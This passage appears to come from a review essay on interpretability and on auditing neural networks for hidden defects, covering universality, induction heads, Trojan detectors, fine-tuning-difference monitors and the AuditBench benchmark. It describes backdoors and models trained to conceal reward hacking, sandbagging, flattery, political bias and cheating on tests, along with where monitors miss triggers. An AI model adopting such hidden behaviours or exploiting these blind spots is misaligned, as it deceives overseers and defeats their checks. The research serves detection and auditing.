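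Neurons are also awkward to treat as variables, because a neuron often responds to several things, while most bytes of memory hold only one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

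To explain this, Olah and colleagues proposed that a network short of neurons can spread one feature over several neurons that mainly detect other features, which they called superposition. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and in the next layer the car feature seems to be spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same place.

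### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* also stated the universality hypothesis, which holds that separately trained networks form analogous features and circuits, even if their architectures and tasks differ. This hypothesis is the nearest counterpart in neural networks to the claim that programmers write similar code.

The best example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges at one orientation. Curve detectors come in families that together cover every orientation. Each one has positive weights from simpler detectors at a similar angle and negative weights from those at the opposite angle, so it responds most when small pieces of curve line up along an arc. Olah and colleagues tested this explanation by setting all the weights by hand, and their version behaved much like the original.

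The researchers saw curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. All four networks also had neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers called their evidence anecdotal because they had compared only a couple of simple features, and not systematically. They suggested that if universality held in its strongest form, people could compile a "periodic table of visual features".

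Olah and colleagues also noticed more abstract patterns, which they called motifs. For example, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads with two mirrored sets of neurons, then combines them in neurons that respond to either. They found the same arrangement of separate cases followed by a union in other places with different content, similar to an idiom in programming.

Networks can share features without sharing a convention. Programmers follow a convention when they write `i = i + 1` instead of `i = 1 + i`, since either would work. Nearly every photograph contains edges and curves, so detecting them is useful for any network trained on photographs. The regularity in curve detectors therefore probably comes from the task and the data, and nothing in training makes it convenient for a human reader.

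### Induction heads

The best-known recurring circuit in language models is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

A transformer keeps a separate set of activations for each token position in the text. Its attention heads move information between positions. A head calculates a query for the current position and a key for each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from that position.

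Suppose the text so far is `Nora Quist smiled . Nora`, and the model has to predict the next token. The circuit uses two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies the identity of each token to the position after it.
2. At the last position, the induction head uses the current token, `Nora`, to form a query for positions that come after `Nora`.
3. One key matches this query, so the head copies mainly from that position.
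4. It copies the identity of the token there, which raises the probability of `Quist`.

After step 1, the positions hold this information:

| Position | Token | Copied from the position before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Nora` | (nothing) |
| 2 | `Quist` | comes after `Nora` |
| 3 | `smiled` | comes after `Quist` |
| 4 | `.` | comes after `smiled` |
| 5 | `Nora` | comes after `.` |

The name doesn't have to appear in the training data, because the circuit uses only the fact that one token followed another. It therefore does much the same job as the cache in Tu and colleagues' model of code. Researchers can test for induction heads with a random sequence of tokens that repeats once. Grammar and general knowledge don't help predict random tokens, so a model that predicts the second half well must be using the first.

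Elhage and colleagues described this circuit in small transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Olsson, Elhage and colleagues examined 34 transformers, the largest with about 13 billion weights, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Models with two or more layers formed induction heads during a short period early in training, when they also abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models, which can't chain two heads in this way, showed no such change. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced the ability to use earlier text. In the largest models, the evidence that induction heads caused this ability was mostly correlational.

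This is strong evidence that one circuit recurs across language models of very different sizes. But the researchers recognised induction heads by what they do, which is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token after it. Heads that do this can have different weights, just as two programmers can write the same idiom differently. The circuit is also useful for almost any text, so circuits for rarer jobs may recur less reliably.

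### Networks that combine permutations

It is hard to show that two circuits in a large language model use the same algorithm, so Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained tiny networks on problems that mathematicians understand completely. They distinguished strong universality, the hypothesis that similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, the hypothesis that the networks share an underlying principle but each implements it in a somewhat arbitrary way.

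Their main task was to combine two permutations (reorderings) of five objects. There are 120 permutations and so 14,400 ordered pairs. A later study of the same task, *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), trains networks on 40% of the pairs and tests them on the other 8,640. The test pairs are new combinations of familiar permutations, so a network that has only memorised its training examples will fail.

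Part of the solution is simple enough to follow by hand. A permutation is even or odd depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, and combining an even one with an odd one gives an odd one. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, describe a neuron that helps to compute this. Its weights give an even left permutation the value 1 and an odd one −1, with the signs reversed for the right permutation. The neuron adds the two values and applies ReLU:

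| Left | Right | Sum | After ReLU | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | even |
| odd | odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | even |
| even | odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | odd |
| odd | even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | odd |

This neuron does not detect the last case, but a second one with all the signs reversed would. A small circuit thus recurred in every network that Stander and colleagues trained, since each had at least two neurons for this task.

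Knowing whether the answer is even or odd only halves the number of possibilities. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks find the answer with representations, which replace each permutation g with a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining permutations. The network looks up the matrices for its inputs a and b, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c a score:

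```
score(c) = trace( ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c)⁻¹ )
```

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, the three matrices cancel to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the simplest representation, each matrix is a single number, 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. Permutations of five objects have six basic representations, not counting a trivial one, and a network can use different selections of them.

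Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven tasks of this kind, four times each, and report that all the networks used this algorithm. In the network they studied most closely, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. But 50 networks trained on the five-object task from different random starting weights learned different representations, and different numbers of them, so someone who fully understands one network still has to check which representations another uses. The researchers conclude that the evidence supports weak universality and counts against the strong version.

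Stander and colleagues repeated the same setup but reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. In their account, neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets. One kind of neuron tests whether the combination of two permutations moves an object from one place to another, say from place 5 to place 1. The right permutation acts first and sends the object in place 5 to some place. The left permutation then sends whatever is in one specific place to place 1. The combination moves the object from place 5 to place 1 exactly when the right permutation sends it to that specific place.

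The neuron checks this by giving the five middle places the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 for the right permutation, and the same values with opposite signs for the left one. The two values sum to zero exactly when the places match. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, and together they identify any permutation of five objects.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later found that both accounts had missed much of the internal structure, and combined them into one. It also used proofs to check how much of the networks' performance the combined account guaranteed. The proofs supported the account for a large fraction of the networks, but many of the others worked differently. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely had only 128 hidden neurons. Since researchers disagreed about what a circuit of that size does,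 many entries in a catalogue for large language models would be uncertain too.

### Different algorithms for the same addition

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a case where networks really did learn different algorithms. Their task was addition that wraps around, as on a clock face where 8 + 7 = 3, but with 59 numbers instead of 12. An earlier study had found that a network trained on such a task places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, using identities like this one:

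```
cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β
```

Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. Other networks used what they call the Pizza algorithm. These also place the numbers around a circle, but they take the average of the two points and get the answer from its direction:

```
average of the points at α and β = cos((α − β)/2) · (point at (α + β)/2)
```

On a 12-hour clock face, the average of the points at 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling 3 gives the sum, 6. But the points at 3 and 9 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre, which has no direction. With 59 numbers, no two points are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close and give a weak signal. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, since two points that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

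Small differences in a network's design or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned, and some networks ran several algorithms side by side. This doesn't rule out a catalogue of circuits, since programmers also have more than one idiom for many jobs, but the catalogue would need several entries for the same task. An auditor who had seen only Clock networks would flag a Pizza network as abnormal even though it adds correctly.

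### Neurons and features across models

For language models, researchers have compared neurons or features in bulk instead of reverse engineering each one. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Neurons have no fixed order, so the researchers matched each neuron in one model with the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens of text. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had consistent counterparts across the models. Most of these had a clear role, such as responding to a particular letter or to a token's position.

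By comparison, Gabel and Su found that about half or more of a typical software project recurred elsewhere when they compared 20-token sequences with names replaced. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because neurons and code fragments are too different. Matching neurons one to one can also miss a feature that two models share but spread across their neurons differently. Even so, an auditor could not recognise most of GPT-2's neurons from a separately trained copy.

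To find features that several neurons share, many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. But the dictionary also varies from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with different random seeds on the same part of Llama 3 8B. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The language model was identical each time, so the differences came entirely from the autoencoders.

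In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) instead trained one dictionary on several image models at once and found shared features ranging from colours and textures to parts of objects. Joint training favours features the models have in common, so this is good evidence that such features exist but weak evidence about how much of each model they make up.

### Whether neurons are readable after all

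In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on single neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features, so autoencoders may not be necessary for tracing circuits.

Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In*, later withdrew its main example of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata reports that nothing later in the network uses the supposed combination of car and dog neurons. Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to the way neurons grow during training. For instance, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's final responses look unrelated, but the later ones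 developed from the earlier ones.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons seemed interpretable even by the most generous measure. Cammarata notes that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak a response must be to be ignored.

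In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used these descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" in two unrelated contexts: text about who wrote one of the Gospels, and text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

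These results weaken one of the main objections to Olah's comparison, since they suggest that many neurons do behave like variables. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the studies from other groups also support it. However, testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum reply to Goodfire, that outsiders can't tell whether the findings hold for leading companies' models with secret architectures.

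A readable neuron in one network also need not have a counterpart in another. The GPT-2 study and the Qwen studies are therefore compatible, because most neurons could have a describable function even if separately trained networks divide functions among their neurons differently. That would help an auditor who can inspect every neuron in a network, but not one who wants to compare a suspicious network with a normal one.

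### Fractured representations

A network could also have readable parts that fit together badly. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues suspect that ordinary training usually produces such networks. They call a representation fractured if a network handles a single concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. They compare these representations to spaghetti code full of copied logic and special cases.

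Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. The network receives the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Because the inputs form a grid, researchers can also display each neuron's behaviour as a picture. One of these networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly picking the ones they liked. Kumar's team gave a second network the same architecture and trained it in the ordinary way to copy the skull.

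The two pictures look the same, but the networks produce them very differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight can change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final output, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways.

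The researchers tested whether the second network would look more organised if they examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They also changed weights along random directions, but the network still looked disorganised. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) accepts their hypothesis and restates it as the causal claim that two networks can match on everything people normally observe and still differ once someone intervenes.

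Whether large models have the same problem is less clear. Kumar and colleagues point to GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but answered 10 instead of 9 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that it used different mechanisms for the two sums. But a single adding circuit could also give different answers if an earlier step supplied it with worse inputs for one question. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such failures become rarer in larger models, but argue that the fracture may persist inside them.

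The permutation networks show that ordinary training does not always produce disorganised networks. They had to generalise to unseen pairs, and they learned compact mechanisms that they reused for thousands of pairs. The skull network, by contrast, was given the correct colour for every pixel, so it gained nothing by learning that the two halves matched. Training on a task that requires generalisation may therefore produce tidier networks, though the permutation tasks are themselves unusually tidy. The readable neurons in Qwen also support this, but a readable neuron can still be one of several copies of the same mechanism.

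Researchers may also disagree about what counts as fracture. The mirrored neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads split one concept into two mechanisms, yet Olah and colleagues admired them as a sophisticated solution. Copied code is highly natural in the statistical sense because a language model predicts a copy easily. A fractured network could therefore contain many recurring patterns, and an auditor might still find one mechanism for a behaviour and miss the others.

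### Whether there is a catalogue of normal circuits

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems with more direct uses. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards safety work that can be useful within about 18 months. Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have been hard to produce, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

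In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn a set of activations into a written description, and a second to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activations, but training doesn't directly reward the description for being true. The description could therefore be plausible but wrong, much as neural decompilers sometimes produce plausible code that behaves differently from the original program.

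This method does not require a catalogue of circuits. Both models start as copies of the network under study and use what that network already learned about human language. The method therefore relies partly on regularity in how people write, even though people did not write the network's weights.

Researchers do not yet have a catalogue of normal circuits that they could use to identify abnormal ones. They have good evidence for a few patterns, such as curve detectors and induction heads, and a growing number of descriptions of neurons in particular models. A statistical bug finder also needs to know how often each pattern occurs and which exceptions are harmless. Nobody has that information for more than a few circuits, and the permutation and clock studies show that an unusual circuit can be correct.

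Flagging every unexplained pole wouldn't work either. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, Cammarata's 2% to 4% would leave 40,000 to 80,000 to investigate, and a harmful mechanism might use only neurons with ordinary descriptions. The weights can also be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) discusses large weights between features that never occur together. These weights look like parts of a circuit but play no useful role in the model's behaviour, so a search for strange connections would probably flag many of them.

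Comparing circuits within a single network may be more practical. Engler and colleagues inferred rules from repeated patterns inside Linux, without comparing it with other operating systems. Curve detectors similarly come in families whose weights rotate with the orientation they detect, so a detector that broke the pattern would be easy to spot. But this works only for circuits that recur many times in a network, and a mechanism for rare misbehaviour may have no similar circuits to compare it with.

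## Tests in which researchers plant a defect in a network

Software engineers can score a bug finder by running it on programs with known bugs. Nobody has a comparable collection of networks that picked up harmful aims by themselves, so researchers train an unwanted behaviour into a network, then check whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. This lets them measure how often the auditors succeed and sometimes how often they raise false alarms.

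A detector also needs a baseline for what is normal. Statistical bug finders take this baseline from the rest of the program. Network auditors have compared a suspicious network with many others, with an earlier version of itself, or with the way such models usually behave. Someone auditing a new frontier model may have neither a large set of similar networks nor a clean earlier version.

### Comparison with other networks

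Most early tests used Trojans, also called backdoors. A network with a Trojan behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, in which case it gives an output the attacker chose. For example, a classifier for road signs might mislabel any stop sign with a certain sticker on it.

In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), researchers trained a small classifier to tell clean networks from ones with Trojans. For each task, they trained 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 with randomly varied Trojans as examples. The classifier receives each network's outputs on ten inputs, but not its weights. For a network with ten classes, that is 100 numbers. The inputs start as random noise and are adjusted along with the classifier during training, to make the outputs of clean and Trojaned networks as different as possible.

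The usual score for such a detector is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it rates a random tampered network as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. This detector's average AUC was above 0.97 on networks for images, speech, electricity use and film reviews. Its AUC ranged from 0.89 to more than 0.99 on trigger shapes that were not used in training. On architectures that were not used in training, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, though the researchers had far fewer training networks for that test.

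The researchers also tried a detector that worked more like a statistical bug finder. It learned only from clean networks and flagged anything unlike them. It was almost perfect on networks trained on electricity data, but no better than guessing on those trained on film reviews and on one kind of Trojan in digit classifiers. They could not explain the difference. For several tasks, the detector needed examples of defects as well as clean networks. Bug finders that flag unusual lines of code have the same problem, because most unusual lines are harmless.

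IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a much longer series of tests, called TrojAI, in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results. Its 26 rounds covered networks that classify images, detect objects, answer questions, navigate simple game worlds, recognise malware and generate text. In a detection round, the organisers gave competing teams some labelled networks to learn from, then ran the teams' detectors on hidden ones.

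Some detectors were classifiers trained on statistics of the weights, such as averages, extremes and singular values. Others applied a linear classifier to the individual weights. The table gives their AUCs in four rounds, along with the best score from any other method.

| Networks | Labelled networks to learn from | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
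| Object detection | 121 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game worlds, earlier round | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 120 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Game worlds, later round | 222 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These methods therefore found strong signs of tampering in the weights of some networks and almost none in others. Reese and colleagues think size is part of the reason. An attacker can spread a Trojan over many tiny changes in a large network, but needs larger changes to individual weights in a small one. They warn that other things also vary with size. For instance, larger networks produce more statistics, so a classifier needs more examples to learn which ones matter.

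Another problem for the linear classifier was that hidden units have no fixed order. For networks trained from random starting weights, the researchers sorted the values in each weight matrix before comparing the matrices. This raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic sign classifiers. But in one TrojAI round, sorting lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture. Networks in these rounds typically started from the same pretrained weights, so their units probably already lined up, and sorting discarded useful information about position.

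Detectors often did badly when the networks changed. The organisers ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the networks from the other two. One team's detectors did well in their own round and poorly in the others. Another team's generalised better with each round, and its last detectors did well on two rounds and passably on the third. Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors coped with new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). What counted as normal therefore depended partly on how the developers had trained the networks.

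Trigger inversion, arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger networks, relied less on what normal weights look like. It searches for an input pattern that makes the network give a particular wrong answer, then tests whether the pattern looks like a planted trigger. This is more like checking a program against a known rule than inferring a rule from common practice, because the auditor already knows that a small patch of pixels shouldn't control the output.

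Other detectors compared parts of the same network, as Engler and colleagues compared parts of Linux. Suppose a trigger makes a network classify any image as "speed limit". The network then has to assign this class to a much wider range of inputs than any other class, so the last layer's weights for it tend to have an unusually large positive sum. An auditor can check for this without a second network. The comparison works because a classifier has many classes that it normally treats similarly, and because theory predicts how this kind of Trojan will change one of them.

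Clean networks caused false alarms when they had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural Trojans, because an attacker could exploit them much like planted triggers. An auditor might welcome such an alarm, since the flaw is real. These alarms are some evidence that the detectors also respond to unintended defects, although a shortcut for recognising cows is very different from a hidden aim.

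Weaker Trojans were harder to find in language models. Four detectors had perfect AUCs in a round where every trigger worked at least 95% of the time. When the organisers tried them on models whose triggers worked less often, their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. There were only 12 such models, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers had hardly affected the scores. Still, unwanted behaviour that arises by accident may well be unreliable too. Reese and colleagues regard Trojans in large language models as an unsolved problem, and the programme did not test models with more than about 7 billion weights. Theorists have shown that some planted behaviour is undetectable in principle.

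False alarms can far outnumber real finds when defects are rare, as with buggy lines of code. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.95, and its scores for clean and tampered networks again follow bell curves of equal width. It catches half of the tampered networks at a threshold that flags 1% of clean ones. If 1 in 1,000 networks on a download site has a Trojan, the detector raises about 20 false alarms for each Trojan it finds.

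### Comparison with the network before fine-tuning

Many published models are fine-tuned copies of another published model, so an auditor can compare the two. Reese and colleagues found that this comparison made detection "significantly easier" when all the tampered networks came from one known source, because the auditor could look for odd behaviour only in what differed from the source. To keep the TrojAI tests hard, they trained networks from scratch whenever they could.

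Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use such a comparison to monitor language models while people are using them. Their method, WeightWatch, needs no examples of the unwanted behaviour:

1. In every layer, take the two weight matrices that write directly into the model's running activations, and subtract their values before fine-tuning from their values afterwards.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the 20 directions along which fine-tuning changed each matrix's output most.
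3. While the model handles ordinary text, measure the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction, and record the highest and lowest values.
4. Flag any later input that goes outside one of these ranges, and widen the range to include it.

A matrix with only four weights shows how the subtraction works:

```
before:  1.0  0.0     after:  1.3  0.0     difference:  0.3  0.0
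         0.0  1.0             0.4  1.0                  0.4  0.0
```

The difference has rank one, so fine-tuning has changed the output only along the direction (0.6, 0.8), whatever the input. Activations of (3, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1 with this direction, and activations of (4, −3), which are perpendicular to it, have a similarity of 0. If ordinary text always gave similarities between −0.2 and 0.3, a similarity of 0.9 would suggest that the input had triggered something the model learned in fine-tuning.

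False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the nth has at most a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and at most the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the probability that the nth input causes a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs this limit is about 0.26%.

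Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. They also tested it on "unlearned" models, which developers had fine-tuned to forget a subject or to stop producing harmful content. For these, the monitor had to flag questions about the forbidden material.

| Models | Relevant replies flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
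| 5 with backdoors from low-rank fine-tuning | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| 45 with backdoors from full fine-tuning | 93–100% (averages by type of trigger) | 0.6% |
| 5 with backdoors from poisoned human feedback | 99.8% (average) | 0.7% |
| 1 trained to forget Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| 1 trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
| 1 trained to block harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

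The 67% came from a single model whose trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI". The researchers think these words were so common in the ordinary chats that the monitor had already recorded their effects as normal. The monitor did much better with different trigger words.

These are good results for a method that starts with no information about the defect. But a monitor can flag a backdoor only when someone uses it. As Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge, an auditor who runs the method on a sample of chats before release will miss any backdoor whose trigger isn't in the sample.

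Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that an auditor can sometimes learn what a model was fine-tuned on from text that has nothing to do with it. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of web text and recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position, they then subtracted one model's activations from the other's and averaged the results:

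```
average difference at position j = (1/10,000) · Σ (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)
```

Because the texts cover many subjects, whatever remains in the average is something that fine-tuning added regardless of subject. The researchers examined it in two ways. They inserted the average into the model's activations on a short artificial prompt and looked at which words the model predicted next. They also added a multiple of the average to the activations while the model answered everyday requests, which exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning.

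One model had learned a preference for cats from training data containing only number sequences. When the researchers added the difference and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cosy cat coffee. It also predicted words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" from the difference alone.

The full test had 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Developers had taught 20 of them false facts, trained six on bad advice, and trained another six to keep a word secret in a guessing game. The last was the model that expressed a love of cats. An AI agent received the readings, could put five questions to the versions of the model from before and after fine-tuning, and then described what the training seemed to be for.

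| Agent | Found at least the broad aim | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|
| With readings, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| With readings, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without readings, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

All 33 models had received narrow training, so these results don't include a false-alarm rate. An agent required to name a purpose may name one even for a model that has none.

### Whether planted defects are too easy to find

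Researchers usually plant a defect by making a small change at the end of training, and they still have the network from just before it. An aim that develops in ordinary training could form gradually over the whole run, alongside everything else the network learns. There may be no clean version to compare against, and any two versions would differ in thousands of unrelated ways. If so, success at finding planted defects might not carry over to the cases that worry auditors most.

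Minder and colleagues tested part of this objection on their own method, and the results mostly support it. They suspected the traces were a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always giving cake-related words a slightly higher probability, even before the text mentions cakes.

To check this, they reran each fine-tuned model with its activations along the trace direction reset to their values in the original model and all other directions unchanged. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, so the trace had helped there. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text, where a constant bias toward text about cakes would make predictions worse. For the third, a Gemma model, resetting the trace direction had no clearer effect on ordinary text than resetting other directions.

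The researchers then mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to the 40,000 about a false fact weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent reached an average grade above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the broad subject. Mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, but this effect was much smaller for two of the models than for the third, a small Llama model, where it was serious. So a model can learn a false fact and still have few readable traces of it. The method seems to detect mainly that the training data was repetitive.

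Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The agents still identified the subject of the narrow training about as well when the researchers compared the final model with its version from before both the chat training and the narrow training. The small change made by the later, narrow training was easier to read than the much broader training before it, as the objection predicts.

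However, weight differences can reveal some effects of broad training. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied WeightWatch to OLMo, Qwen and Llama, three families of published models with no planted defect. They ran a million chats through one model from each family, and another language model summarised the ten chats most similar to each direction and the ten least similar. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. In a follow-up test with 50 requests where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in half of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The researchers knew of no earlier report of Qwen's frequent emoji use.

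OLMo's developers have published its fine-tuning data, so the researchers could also check what the method had missed. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the examples but did not appear in the summary of any direction. Mathematics made up about 5% to 8%, but only 1.5% of the directions involved it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some training data doesn't change a model much, and OLMo was indeed poor at mathematics. Alternatively, the method may miss changes it should find. The test can't show which explanation is right, because nobody has a complete list of what fine-tuning changed.

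Even this audit required the model's weights from before fine-tuning. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same decomposition without subtracting those earlier weights, detection of planted behaviour ranged from perfect to nearly random, depending on the model. An auditor looking for something a model learned in pretraining, the long first stage before any fine-tuning, would have nothing useful to subtract except randomly initialised weights.

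A detector can find a defect even when the network learned it along with its main task, rather than later. The digit and traffic-sign classifiers were trained from scratch with their Trojans, and the linear classifier still detected them with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90. But the researchers had 250 labelled networks for each task, half of them clean, which gave them another kind of clean reference. Training hundreds of frontier models with and without a hidden aim would be far too expensive, and developers would first have to know how to produce such an aim.

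### Comparison with a model's usual behaviour

An auditor with no defect-free model for comparison can still look for behaviour that would be strange in any assistant. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its training scored answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with another exercise from 2025, in which auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Talking to the models was not enough to identify them.

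Games with human teams are hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a benchmark for AI auditors. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

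The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe a model with it. They then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour, using one of two methods. One used only examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the other, called KTO, also penalised answers that did. This produced 14 · 2 · 2 = 56 models.

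The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model from 2025. It could chat with the model under investigation and use one extra tool at a time. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text instead of answering as an assistant | 58.0% |
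| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has started | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic behaviour tester | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second language model to write many varied prompts. Without the second model, they were no better than ordinary chat, because the auditor used them too rarely or badly.

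One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Ordinary questions rarely revealed this. When the auditor made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs for one version of the model and 14 of 16 for another.

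Tools that read the model's internal activity helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation but not of regulation in general. The auditor discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, but in 8 with a list of active features from a sparse autoencoder. These features gave little benefit on average over all 56 models. For the model that cheated on programming problems, the features clearly pointed to programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

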